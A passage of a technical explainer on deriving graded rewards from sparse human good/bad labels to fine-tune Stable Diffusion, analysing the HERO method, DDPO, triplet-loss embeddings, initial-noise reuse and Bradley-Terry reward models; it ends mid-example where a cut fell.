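# Learning graded reward signals from sparse human preference labels

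## Background: human labels, rewards and reinforcement learning fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a generative model, such as one that produces images or text, towards outputs that people prefer. People judge samples of the model's output, some procedure turns the judgements into numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Developers of large models buy judgements in bulk. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, getting the most out of human data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A single person who wants one particular kind of picture has only a few minutes to spare and gives much coarser labels.

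*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen et al., 2024) uses human labels to fine-tune (that is, to train further) the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.5. An evaluator sees a batch of 64 images made from one prompt, such as "narcissus by a quiet spring and its reflection in the water", marks each image good or bad, and then picks the best of the good ones. For most tasks, evaluators saw eight batches, or 512 images in all. Each good-or-bad mark took about half a second and picking the best image took three to five seconds, so labelling a batch takes well under a minute. The training algorithm, however, needs a number for every image, which the evaluator has not given. Good images could get 1 and bad ones 0, but perhaps the best image should get more than 1, and perhaps a good image that was nearly picked as best should get more than one that was barely marked good.

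### How much the labels contain

A good-or-bad label judges a single output. A pairwise comparison records which of two outputs a person prefers, and picking the best of a set extends this to more outputs. Comparisons don't show whether the preferred output is good in absolute terms. Lambert points out that it is often merely better than the alternatives shown. For example, a person may prefer one image of a hand to another even though both hands have six fingers. Good-or-bad labels don't record differences in quality within each category, so two good images get the same label even if the evaluator thinks one is much better.

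Information theory limits how much information each type of label can provide. A yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers yields one bit, and a choice among *n* equally likely options yields log₂ *n* bits. For a batch of 64 images, 20 of them good, the limits are as follows.

| What the evaluator does | Most it can contain |
|---|---|
| Compares one pair of images | 1 bit |
| Picks the best of the 20 good images | log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits |
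| Marks all 64 images good or bad | 64 bits |
| Rates all 64 images from 1 to 5 | 64 × log₂ 5 ≈ 149 bits |
| Ranks all 64 images from best to worst | log₂ 64! ≈ 296 bits |

Sixty-four binary labels carry at most 64 bits of information, and they reach that maximum only if good and bad images are equally common and the labels are independent. With 20 good images in 64, the average falls to 0.90 bits per label, or about 57 bits for the batch. It falls further when good images are rarer. Hiranaka and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew a normal hand in 11.9% of its attempts before fine-tuning, and at that rate a label carries about 0.53 bits.

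Choosing a favourite image takes as long as giving six to ten binary labels and adds at most 4.3 bits, so an evaluator who cared only about bits might do better to label a few more images. But bits are a poor final measure of how useful a label is. The aim of reinforcement learning is higher reward, and *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats information only as a means to that end. Practitioners sometimes discard information deliberately. Lambert notes that some early work on language models collected comparisons on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal for training.

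These ceilings matter for graded scores, meaning rewards that can take many values. A batch of 64 images with 20 good ones implies 899 pairwise comparisons, because each good image beats each of the 44 bad ones and the favourite also beats the 19 other good ones. All 899 follow from the same 68 or so bits, and no calculation on the labels alone can reveal more about what the evaluator wants. If a method gives the 64 images 64 different scores, the extra gradation comes from the images themselves or from what a network has already learned about images, and it may not match the ranking the evaluator would have given.

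### Reward, policy gradient and advantage

The simplest reward copies the labels:

$$r(x_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the evaluator marked image } x_i \text{ good} \\ 0 & \text{if she marked it bad.} \end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning treats the generator as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. Write $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces output $x$ from prompt $c$. Training tries to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$ of the model's outputs, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

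$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c) \,\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the change in the parameters that would make output $x$ more likely. The algorithm computes this change for every sampled output, multiplies it by the output's reward and takes the average. It doesn't use the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from a person clicking on pictures. But the formula requires samples from the current model. After each update the model produces somewhat different images, so the evaluator has to look at a new batch. Labels that are collected during training for the current model's outputs are called online feedback.

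With rewards of 1 and 0, the bad images contribute nothing to the update. Most implementations therefore replace the reward with an advantage, the reward after subtracting the batch average $\bar r$ and dividing by the batch standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Subtracting a constant from the rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the terms $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ average to zero over the model's own samples. It also usually makes the gradient estimate less noisy. In the example batch, the average reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each good image gets an advantage of +1.48 and each bad one gets −0.67. The update now lowers the probability of the bad images as well as raising that of the good ones.

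After normalisation, rewards of 1 and 0, of 10 and 5, or of 1 and −1 all produce the same advantages, so the choice of numbers makes no difference with two kinds of label. It does matter with a third. If the favourite gets a reward of 2, its advantage is +3.33, against +1.34 for the other good images and −0.65 for the bad ones. A reward of 5 would put the favourite much further ahead of the other good images. The evaluator picked a favourite without stating how much better it was, so somebody has to choose the size of its reward.

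If every image in a batch gets the same label, the rewards don't vary and the update has no signal to learn from. Coarse labels can therefore only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case, the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", on which their starting model never succeeded. They judged that training on this prompt alone would hardly ever have improved the results, which got better because they also trained on other prompts.

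### From noise to image, and how DDPO assigns the reward

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, developers add random noise to real images in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure random noise, called the initial noise $x_T$, and removes a little of it at each of $T$ steps, guided by the text prompt. Hiranaka and colleagues used 50 steps for most tasks. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that Stable Diffusion works in a compressed space to save computation. The final step therefore produces a latent $x_0$, a compact array of numbers, which a separate decoder expands into the picture that the evaluator sees.

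This poses a problem for the policy gradient, which needs $\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, the log-probability of the finished image. Very many noisy paths can end in the same image, and nobody can add up their probabilities exactly. Black and colleagues avoided the sum with a method that they called denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. A single denoising step is easy to handle: the model computes a mean and the sampler adds a known amount of Gaussian noise, so the probability of moving from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ has an exact formula. DDPO treats each step as one action in a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy latent; the action is the next, slightly cleaner latent; the reward is zero until the last step, which receives the reward of the final image. The gradient becomes

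$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c) \,\right],$$

where in practice an advantage takes the place of $r$. Black and colleagues normalised the reward separately for each prompt, so that an image competed only with others made from the same words.

One number thus multiplies all 50 steps. If the evaluator rejects an image because the reflection shows a flower that is not on the bank, the update discourages the steps that laid out the scene and the steps that sharpened the petals equally. Lamba and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, since the final reward does not show which step went wrong. The same problem arises outside image generation. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) analyses learners that receive one binary label after a whole sequence of actions.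 Averaging eventually separates helpful steps from harmful ones, but it takes many samples.

Black and colleagues could evaluate rewards for many images because their rewards were automatic. They used the size of the compressed image file, a program's prediction of aesthetic ratings, and the agreement between the prompt and a second model's description of the image. On the first two rewards, they compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which repeats ordinary diffusion training on the model's own samples and gives high-reward samples more weight. DDPO reached higher rewards for the same number of reward evaluations, but each round of sampling and training still used 256 new images, and the runs used tens of thousands. At half a second per image, labelling 50,000 images would take one person about seven hours without a break.

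One version of DDPO gets more out of each label by making several updates from the same batch. It corrects for how the model has changed since it produced the images, and clips any change that grows too large. Black and colleagues made four updates per batch and found that they needed a much tighter clip than is usual in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, still treats each denoising step as an action with a reward only at the end. It lists proximal policy optimization (the source of the clipping rule) and group relative policy optimization (which computes advantages within a group of samples) as suitable algorithms. Both take the reward as given. With 512 labels instead of 50,000, much depends on how well each reward guides the model's updates.

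### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the triplet loss

One way to obtain finer rewards from coarse labels is to measure how alike the images are. An embedding is a learned map $f$ from an output to a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The usual measure of likeness between two arrows $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

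Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013) observe in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* that such off-the-shelf measures often miss what matters in a particular task. For example, two pictures of flowers by a spring may be nearly identical in color and layout even though only one has a correct reflection. Training the map from pictures to vectors on human judgements addresses this problem.

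That idea comes from metric learning, a field that Bellet and colleagues date to a 2002 paper by Xing and others. Xing's method worked from pairs of items marked similar or dissimilar and looked for a distance that kept the similar pairs close. Other researchers, among them Schultz, whose method *Active Metric Learning from Relative Comparisons* (2014) describes, worked from relative statements: item A is more like B than like C. The triplet loss turns such statements into a training objective for neural networks. In the form that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used for face recognition, each triplet consists of an anchor $a$, a positive example $p$ (another photograph of the same person) and a negative example $n$ (a photograph of somebody else). The loss for one triplet is

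$$L = \max\left(0,\; \lVert f(a) - f(p) \rVert^2 - \lVert f(a) - f(n) \rVert^2 + \alpha \right).$$

Training lowers the loss by moving the positive towards the anchor and the negative away, until the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin $\alpha$, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. They fixed every vector at length 1, so squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*) and ordering images by distance is the same as ordering them by cosine similarity.

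If a positive has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, its squared distance is 0.4. A negative at 0.75 has a squared distance of 0.5, which is only 0.1 farther. This falls short of the 0.2 margin, so the loss is 0.1. If the negative is at 0.6 instead, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. The formula does not compare one positive with another. If two good images both clear the margin, their order relative to the anchor comes from the network and the images, and has not been checked against any label.

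With the favourite as anchor, the example batch gives 19 × 44 = 836 triplets, all from one minute's labels. Schroff and colleagues trained on 100 to 200 million face images, where the choice of anchor hardly mattered because any photograph of a person could serve for that person. The "good" images in a preference batch are less interchangeable, because they can be good in different ways and the favourite may have been chosen for a detail that the others lack.

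### Three approaches and four questions

An engineer with a labelled batch can use the labels directly, either as rewards of 1 and 0 or by training the generator on preferred and rejected outputs, as the method D3PO does. A second option is to fit a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict a scalar score for outputs it has not seen. Reward models usually assume, following Bradley-Terry, that the probability of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. A third option is to train an embedding on the labels and score each output by its cosine similarity to an anchor, as Hiranaka and colleagues did.

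Four questions divide these approaches:

1. Does a graded score tell the training algorithm anything useful about the evaluator's wishes that the binary labels do not already contain?
2. If the score is a similarity, should the anchor be the single favourite or the centroid, the average of the embeddings of all the good outputs?
3. How do similarity scores from a few hundred labels compare with reward models, which usually need many more labels but can serve many users and prompts?
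4. Do the scores still track what people want after long training, or does over-optimisation set in, with the measured reward rising while the images stall or get worse?

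## The case for scoring outputs by similarity in a learned embedding

Someone who wants a particular kind of picture can rarely find a reward model for it, because the available ones predict what people in general like. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Human-Feedback Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Online Diffusion Model Finetuning*. They write that training a new reward model that works on unseen images typically takes over 100,000 samples. D3PO needs no reward model, but by their count it needs 5,000 to 10,000 labels per task. Their method, HERO, scores only the images that the evaluator has just labelled, so it "bypasses reward model training by directly converting human feedback into learning signals".

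They also argue that the score is finer-grained than the labels, because it separates good images that are nearly the best from those that are barely good. They offer this only as a possible reason graded scores beat binary rewards on the one prompt where they compared the two.

This method adds little work. The evaluator has already looked at every image by the time she picks a favourite, and even with 128 candidates the choice took about ten seconds. Hiranaka and colleagues give a pessimistic estimate of the total effort for the prompt "1 hand", on which the evaluator gave 1,152 good-or-bad labels over nine batches. If picking each batch's favourite takes as much effort as giving 20 labels, the total is equivalent to 1,332 labels. The network that turns labels into scores is also far easier to train than Stable Diffusion.

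This argument is good for someone who has an unusual request and ten minutes to spend on it. It supports the claim about finer scores less well, because the evaluator never marked any image as "barely good". Whether the added detail reflects her taste depends on how the algorithm produces it.

### One round of training

HERO repeats a cycle of six steps, which Hiranaka and colleagues also summarise on their project page:

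1. Stable Diffusion generates a batch of images from one prompt. The program stores each image's initial noise and its final latent.
2. The evaluator marks each image good or bad and picks the best of the good ones.
3. The program trains a small embedding network on the labelled latents.
4. It scores every image in the batch by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the best image.
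5. DDPO updates Stable Diffusion, with the scores as rewards.
6. The program draws the initial noises for the next batch from the neighbourhood of the noises that produced good images, with extra weight on the best one.

The cycle ends when the evaluator is satisfied or the labelling budget runs out.

The favourite image is the anchor both when the network trains and when the program computes rewards, and it is the centre from which much of the next batch comes. It therefore influences training much more than its maximum of 4.3 bits suggests, and a careless choice affects all three steps.

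### The embedding network

The network takes the final latent as input, so it doesn't have to process the full-size picture. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, reduce the latent to an 8 × 8 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, then maps these 4,096 numbers to the embedding, a vector of the same length.

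During training, the 4,096-dimensional embedding passes through a projection head, three more fully connected layers that shrink it to 2,048, then 1,024 and finally 512 numbers. The triplet loss applies to those 512 numbers. For the reward, the program computes cosine similarity directly on the 4,096-dimensional embedding, without the projection head.

Hiranaka and colleagues adapted this design from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related items close together and unrelated ones far apart. Researchers usually apply it to large collections of unlabelled data, whereas HERO applies it to a few dozen images at a time, and a person decides which belong together.

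The network, which they call simple, is small compared with an image generator but large compared with its training data. The fully connected layer that produces the embedding has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, and the head has about 11 million more. With some 28 million adjustable weights and only 64 good-or-bad labels in a batch, the network could probably separate the good images from the bad ones in a great many ways, and the labels do not determine which one it learns.

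The network keeps its weights from one round to the next, but the anchor changes because every batch has its own favourite. A similarity of 0.8 in the third round is therefore measured against a different image from a similarity of 0.8 in the fourth, so scores are comparable only within a batch. That is enough for DDPO, which relies on comparisons between images in the same batch.

### The loss, and a sign error in print

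Write $E$ for the embedding network and $g$ for the projection head, so that an image with final latent $x$ has the head output $h = g(E(x))$. Let $h_*$ be the head output for the best image, $h_+$ for another good image and $h_-$ for a bad one. In this notation, Hiranaka and colleagues print the loss as

$$L_{\text{printed}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; S(h_*, h_+) - S(h_*, h_-) + \alpha\right)\right],$$

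where the average runs over pairs of one good and one bad image. They define $S$ as cosine similarity and set the margin $\alpha$ to 0.5.

The formula has the same form as the triplet loss that Schroff and colleagues used for faces, but it uses similarities where theirs used distances. Distance shrinks as two images become more alike, while similarity grows, so minimising the printed loss makes the best image less similar to the other good images and more similar to the bad ones. The program would then give its highest rewards, after that of the best image itself, to images that the evaluator rejected.

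Swapping the two similarities corrects the loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; S(h_*, h_-) - S(h_*, h_+) + \alpha\right)\right].$$

The result is the same if we keep the printed order and read $S$ as cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), because the 1s cancel and the signs reverse.

The error is very probably only in the notation. Hiranaka and colleagues write that good images cluster around the best one in the trained embedding but not in Stable Diffusion's own latents. The corrected loss produces these clusters, while the printed loss would break them up. The reported success rates also rose during training, which would be surprising if the rewards had favoured bad images. Anyone reimplementing the method would be safer checking the sign in the released training code than copying the equation.

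HERO's margin of 0.5 in cosine similarity is large. It covers a quarter of the range from −1 to 1 and corresponds to a gap of 1.0 in squared distance, five times the margin that Schroff and colleagues used. If a good image's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the best image's, a bad image's embedding must be at least 60 degrees away to satisfy the margin.

### A worked example with five images

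Suppose a batch contains five images whose embeddings have two dimensions instead of 4,096. For simplicity, assume the head leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the loss and the reward use the same vectors.

| Image | Label | Embedding | Similarity to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | best | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A | good | (0.9, 0.44) | 0.9 |
| B | good | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| C | bad | (0.3, 0.95) | 0.3 |
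| D | bad | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |

All five vectors have a length of about 1, so each similarity is the first coordinate, apart from rounding. Two good images and two bad ones make four triplets with the favourite as anchor.

| Good image | Bad image | Corrected loss | Printed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | max(0, 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.5) = 0 | 1.1 |
| A | D | max(0, −0.5 − 0.9 + 0.5) = 0 | 1.9 |
| B | C | max(0, 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.2 | 0.8 |
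| B | D | max(0, −0.5 − 0.6 + 0.5) = 0 | 1.6 |
| Average | | 0.05 | 1.35 |

Under the corrected loss, only the triplet of B and C is active. B is more similar to the favourite than C is, but by 0.3 instead of the required 0.5. A training step therefore moves B towards the favourite and C away from it. Images A and D contribute no gradient, although their embeddings may shift a little because the network uses the same weights for every image. If, for example, B reaches 0.7 and C falls to 0.2, the loss on this batch is zero and the batch produces no further updates.

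The same arrangement has a high printed loss, even though it is nearly what the evaluator asked for. All four triplets are active, and the loss would reach zero only if each bad image were at least 0.5 more similar to the favourite than either good image.

### From similarities to an update

The program then uses the similarities as rewards. If it normalises them within the batch, as Black and colleagues did for DDPO, the five images get the following advantages. The last column shows the advantages they would get from rewards of 1 and 0.

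| Image | Similarity | Advantage from similarity | Advantage from binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1 | +1.00 | +0.82 |
| A (good) | 0.9 | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| B (good) | 0.6 | +0.26 | +0.82 |
| C (bad) | 0.3 | −0.30 | −1.22 |
| D (bad) | −0.5 | −1.78 | −1.22 |

Both kinds of reward make the good images more likely and the bad ones less likely. The graded rewards act mainly on the favourite, A and D, and have little effect on B and C. This is a better use of the batch if B is a borderline picture and C a near miss. But if the evaluator likes B as much as A, the update gives B only a third of the reinforcement it should.

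Graded rewards also remove the need to choose the size of the favourite's bonus, which a scheme with rewards of 1, 0 and a bonus would require. The favourite always scores exactly 1, because every vector has a cosine similarity of 1 to itself, and its lead over the other good images depends on where the network has placed them in the embedding. This also means that the evaluator can't choose how large the lead is.

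The update published by Hiranaka and colleagues multiplies each term by the similarity itself, without subtracting an average. With that formula, the positive score of 0.3 would push the model towards C, an image that the evaluator rejected. Normalising the scores by subtracting the batch average makes C's score slightly negative, so the update mildly discourages C instead.

HERO uses the variant of DDPO that Black and colleagues found to perform best, but applies the reward only to the last few denoising steps instead of to all of them. On the hand task, which used 20 denoising steps, this cut the evaluator's wait while the model trained between batches from 595 seconds to 150. Hiranaka and colleagues judged that the shorter version worked reasonably well. Labelling the 128 images in a batch takes about 74 seconds, at half a second per image plus ten seconds to choose the favourite. HERO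 also updates Stable Diffusion through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

The first denoising steps largely decide the layout of a picture, such as where the cat sits in relation to the box, and the late steps mostly refine it. Leaving out the early steps means that the reward affects them only indirectly, through the weights that all the steps share. Getting the composition right may therefore depend largely on the choice of initial noise.

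### Scoring the images it was trained on

HERO trains the embedding on a batch of images and then uses it to score the same batch. Testing a network on its own training examples is usually a mistake in machine learning, because a network that has memorised them will look better than it is. It is legitimate here because the network only has to score images that the evaluator has already judged. She also judges each new batch, and the network trains again before scoring it.

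A reward model has a harder task because it must predict judgements of images that nobody has labelled, and those images look less and less like its training examples as the generator changes. This is why it needs so many more examples. HERO avoids the problem by keeping a person involved throughout training, but loses the main benefit of a reward model, which is that once trained it can score large numbers of images without an evaluator.

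But the argument from generalisation covers only the split between good and bad. For that split, a network that had memorised the labels would be good enough. The labels don't, however, rank A above B or C above D. If the network's scores for these pairs match the evaluator's taste, it has generalised from the comparisons that the labels imply to comparisons she never made.

The loss does little to determine how images are ranked within each class. In the five-image example, training can stop once the similarities are 1, 0.9 (A), 0.7 (B), 0.2 (C) and −0.5 (D). If A and B swap values, and C and D do too, the similarities still fit the labels perfectly and the loss is still zero, but the order within each class is reversed.

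Hiranaka and colleagues write that using the best image in the loss produces a gradation within the good and bad categories. The images do end up at different similarities, but only the favourite's place at the top comes from a label. The rest of the order within each category comes from the network's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. That bias depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the point at which training stops.

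A network of this kind usually maps similar inputs to similar outputs, so a good image whose latent resembles the favourite's will probably score well. If the evaluator picked a picture for its especially clean reflection, other pictures with clean reflections may end up nearby, but so may pictures that merely place the flower on the same side of the spring. This is because the fully connected layer receives the whole 8 × 8 grid with positions intact, and the labels contain no information that position is irrelevant.

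Scoring by similarity can penalise an image that the evaluator marked good. Suppose a batch of 12 contains the favourite, eight good images at a similarity of 0.9, one good image at 0.5 and two bad images at 0. Every triplet meets the margin, so the loss is zero. But the average similarity is 0.725, so the good image at 0.5 gets an advantage of −0.65, and DDPO makes the model less likely to produce it. With rewards of 1 and 0, the same image would have had an advantage of +0.45. The risk grows as training succeeds, because the average rises when most images are good, and the good images most likely to fall below it are those that look unlike the favourite.

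The loss and the reward also differ in where they apply: the loss acts on the output of the projection head, and the reward acts on the embedding before it. For example, a head could keep the first coordinate of a three-coordinate embedding, triple the second and discard the third.

| Image | Embedding | Similarity to best, in embedding | Output of head | Similarity to best, after head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
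| Best | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Good | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 1 |
| Bad | (0.7, 0.71, 0) | 0.7 | (0.7, 2.13) | 0.31 |

After the head, the good image scores 0.69 higher than the bad one and the loss is zero. In the embedding, where the program computes the reward, the bad image scores higher. So the rewards may not preserve even the split between good and bad, which the labels do determine. The example is contrived, and HERO's results suggest that such reversals are not the norm. A user could rule them out by using the labels the program already has to check, before each update, that every good image has a higher reward than every bad one.

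### Starting the next batch from noise that worked

The sixth step has nothing to do with the embedding. For a given prompt, some initial noises lead to better pictures than others. HERO keeps the noises behind the good images and draws new ones close to them:

$$x_T \sim \beta\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(x_T^{\text{best}},\, \varepsilon^2 I\right) + \frac{1-\beta}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} \mathcal{N}\!\left(x_T^{(i)},\, \varepsilon^2 I\right).$$

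Here $G$ is the set of good images, $x_T^{(i)}$ is the initial noise of image $i$, and $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \varepsilon^2 I)$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\varepsilon^2$ in every coordinate. To draw a new noise, the program picks the best image's noise with probability $\beta$, and otherwise one of the good images' noises at random, then adds a small random disturbance. Only the first batch starts from ordinary noise.

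Hiranaka and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\varepsilon^2$ to 0.1. In the example batch with 20 good images, the next 64 would include on average about 34 derived from the favourite and between one and two from each of the other good images. Each new noise is a close copy of the noise it came from, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, whereas two independent noises in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity near 0.

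Starting from a good noise helps only if the picture depends on that noise. Hiranaka and colleagues prove that when the sampler takes a finite number of steps, the final latent keeps some dependence on the initial noise. Their sampler also adds fresh randomness at each denoising step, so even identical starting noise would not reproduce the same picture. The proof does not establish how strong the dependence is, so the benefit of a good starting noise has to be measured by experiment.

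They tested $\beta$ on the prompt "a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box", with three runs per setting. When every new noise came from the best image ($\beta$ = 1), success averaged 70.8% at the end of training. The runs differed widely early on, and the authors warn that relying on one noise can trap the model in a mediocre solution. Drawing evenly from all the good images ($\beta$ = 0) gave a similar final rate with less of that risk. The mixed setting ($\beta$ = 0.5) did best, reaching 75.0% on this prompt in the main experiments. But the standard deviation across three runs was 13 points, so a lead of about four points is weak evidence that 0.5 is better than either extreme.

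The more important comparison is with ordinary noise in every round, which would show whether reuse helps at all. Hiranaka and colleagues conclude that it does, but their sentence reporting the result is garbled. They write that with ordinary noise the success rate "does not grow significantly slower", presumably meaning that it grew more slowly or hardly grew.

Some of the improvement in HERO's success rates may come from reusing good starting noise rather than from a better model. In the main experiments, evaluators counted successes among the final-round images, which were generated from reused noise, while the baseline images from the original Stable Diffusion came from ordinary noise. A run that reused noise without changing any weights would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. The comparison is fair to HERO as a complete method, since users are meant to keep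 the final set of noises and generate from it with the new weights, but it is weaker evidence for the similarity score alone.

The policy gradient remains valid under this scheme because DDPO treats the initial noise as the starting state and only adjusts the probabilities of the steps that follow. The noises can therefore come from any distribution. But the update improves the average reward for pictures that start from the chosen noises, and pictures that start from other noises improve only as far as what the model learns generalizes to them.

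Hiranaka and colleagues prove that noise from the new distribution has nearly the same length as ordinary noise if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. They say this still holds after a few rounds, but their proof covers only a single redraw from ordinary noise. By their formula, each redraw adds 0.1 to the variance of every coordinate, which starts at 1. One redraw therefore makes the noise about 5% longer. By the eighth batch, after seven redraws, the variance is 1.7 and the noise is about 30% longer than what Stable Diffusion normally starts from. The evaluator may filter out much of the damage by rejecting pictures that look wrong, and the fine-tuning may adapt to the longer noise. Rescaling each new noise to the usual length would remove the problem without any drawback.

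### The starting model has to succeed sometimes

Every step after the second depends on at least one good image. Without one, the evaluator has no favourite to pick, so the program has no anchor for the loss or the reward, and no noise worth reusing. Hiranaka and colleagues say they assume that the original model produces images matching the prompt with non-zero probability. They explain that HERO raises the proportion of successes but does not produce images that the original model could not.

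In practice, the probability of a good image has to be well above zero. If one image in a hundred is good, a batch of 64 contains no good image 53% of the time. If one in twenty is good, this happens only about 4% of the time, but a typical batch still has only three good images. The network then gets two good examples besides the favourite, and the next batch has very few noises to start from.

HERO's test tasks were far from this limit. The hand prompt was the hardest, with a starting success rate of 11.9%, so its batches of 128 would contain about 15 good images at first. The other four prompts in the main set started between 35% and 42%, or 23 to 27 good images in the first 64. The experiments therefore show that HERO can turn occasional success into frequent success, but they don't show how well it works when success is rare.

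Reusing noise could make it harder for HERO to build on rare successes. In reinforcement learning, *exploration* means trying varied actions to find out which ones work. HERO does most of its exploration in the first batch, then samples near what has already worked. *DiffExp* (2025) instead makes samples more diverse during fine-tuning, on the grounds that reward optimisation depends on which samples the model happens to produce. One of its test prompts is "a dolphin riding a bike", for which Black and colleagues had relied on training with other prompts. HERO trains on one prompt at a time, so an evaluator who finds nothing good in the first batch can only generate another batch or ask for something easier.

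## The case for training a reward model

With HERO, the evaluator has to label new batches for each new prompt, because the favourites, the reused noises and the scores are all specific to the old one. A reward model can score images for any prompt, so an engineer has to collect judgements and train it only once.

The saving grows with the number of prompts. Labelling 512 images takes about five minutes, which is cheap for one person with one request. But Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, fine-tuned image generators on 10,000 prompts. At 512 labels each, those prompts would need 5.1 million labels and some 800 hours of clicking. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on a similar number of human votes, about 5 million, and it can also score images for prompts outside the 10,000. Smaller reward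 models pay off sooner. One that needs 100,000 labels, the figure Hiranaka and colleagues give, breaks even with HERO after about 195 prompts if the labels cost the same. (Comparing two images probably takes longer than half a second, which would raise that number.)

Automatic scores also allow training runs as long as those of Black and colleagues. Lamba and colleagues add that a reward model's scores are differentiable. The engineer can compute how a small change in the image would change the score and pass that gradient back through the denoising steps. This avoids the noisy estimates of a policy gradient.

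A reward model is also easy to test. An engineer can set aside some of the human judgements, train on the rest, and count how often the model agrees with those it has not seen. When the judgements compare pairs, random guessing agrees 50% of the time. HERO sets no labels aside for such a test.

The main objection to training a reward model is the number of labels it needs. That number depends on the kind of label and on how much of the network has to be trained from scratch.

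### Three losses for three kinds of label

Most reward models for images learn from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives each image $x$ made from prompt $c$ a positive strength $e^{r(x,c)}$ and assumes that people choose between two images in proportion to their strengths. Writing $r_i$ for $r(x_i, c)$,

$$P(x_i \succ x_j \mid c) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

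Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives the second form, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two images with equal scores each win half the time. An image that scores 1 higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and taking the negative logarithm turns it into a sum over pairs of a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$:

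$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

A pair that the model orders correctly by 2 points adds 0.13 to the loss, while a pair it orders wrongly by 2 points adds 2.13. The gradient is about seven times larger for the wrongly ordered pair, so training concentrates on the model's mistakes.

Good-or-bad labels need no pairs. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the evaluator marked image $i$ good and 0 if she marked it bad. An ordinary classifier treats $\sigma(r_i)$ as the probability of a good mark and minimises

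$$L_{\text{class}} = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log \sigma(r_i) + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - \sigma(r_i)) \,\right].$$

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained both pairwise and classifier reward models. They tested the pairwise models by how often they ranked the preferred response higher, and the classifiers by whether their score was close to the label of 0 or 1.

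For the choice of a favourite from the set $G$ of good images, the natural extension of Bradley-Terry is a softmax, in which each image's chance of being chosen is its share of the total strength:

$$L_{\text{best}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_*}}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{r_j}},$$

where $r_*$ is the favourite's score. With two images in $G$ this is the Bradley-Terry loss again. With 20 good images and equal scores it comes to ln 20, or about 3.0, which is the same quantity as the 4.3 bits in the evaluator's choice, measured in natural units.

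### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Replace $r(x,c)$ with $r(x,c) + b(c)$, where $b(c)$ is any number that depends on the prompt but not on the image, and it cancels:

$$\left[r_w + b(c)\right] - \left[r_l + b(c)\right] = r_w - r_l.$$

The comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant also cancels in the best-of-set loss, but not in the classifier loss, where a score of zero means an even chance of a good mark. Suppose a model scores five images as follows, and somebody then adds 3 to every score.

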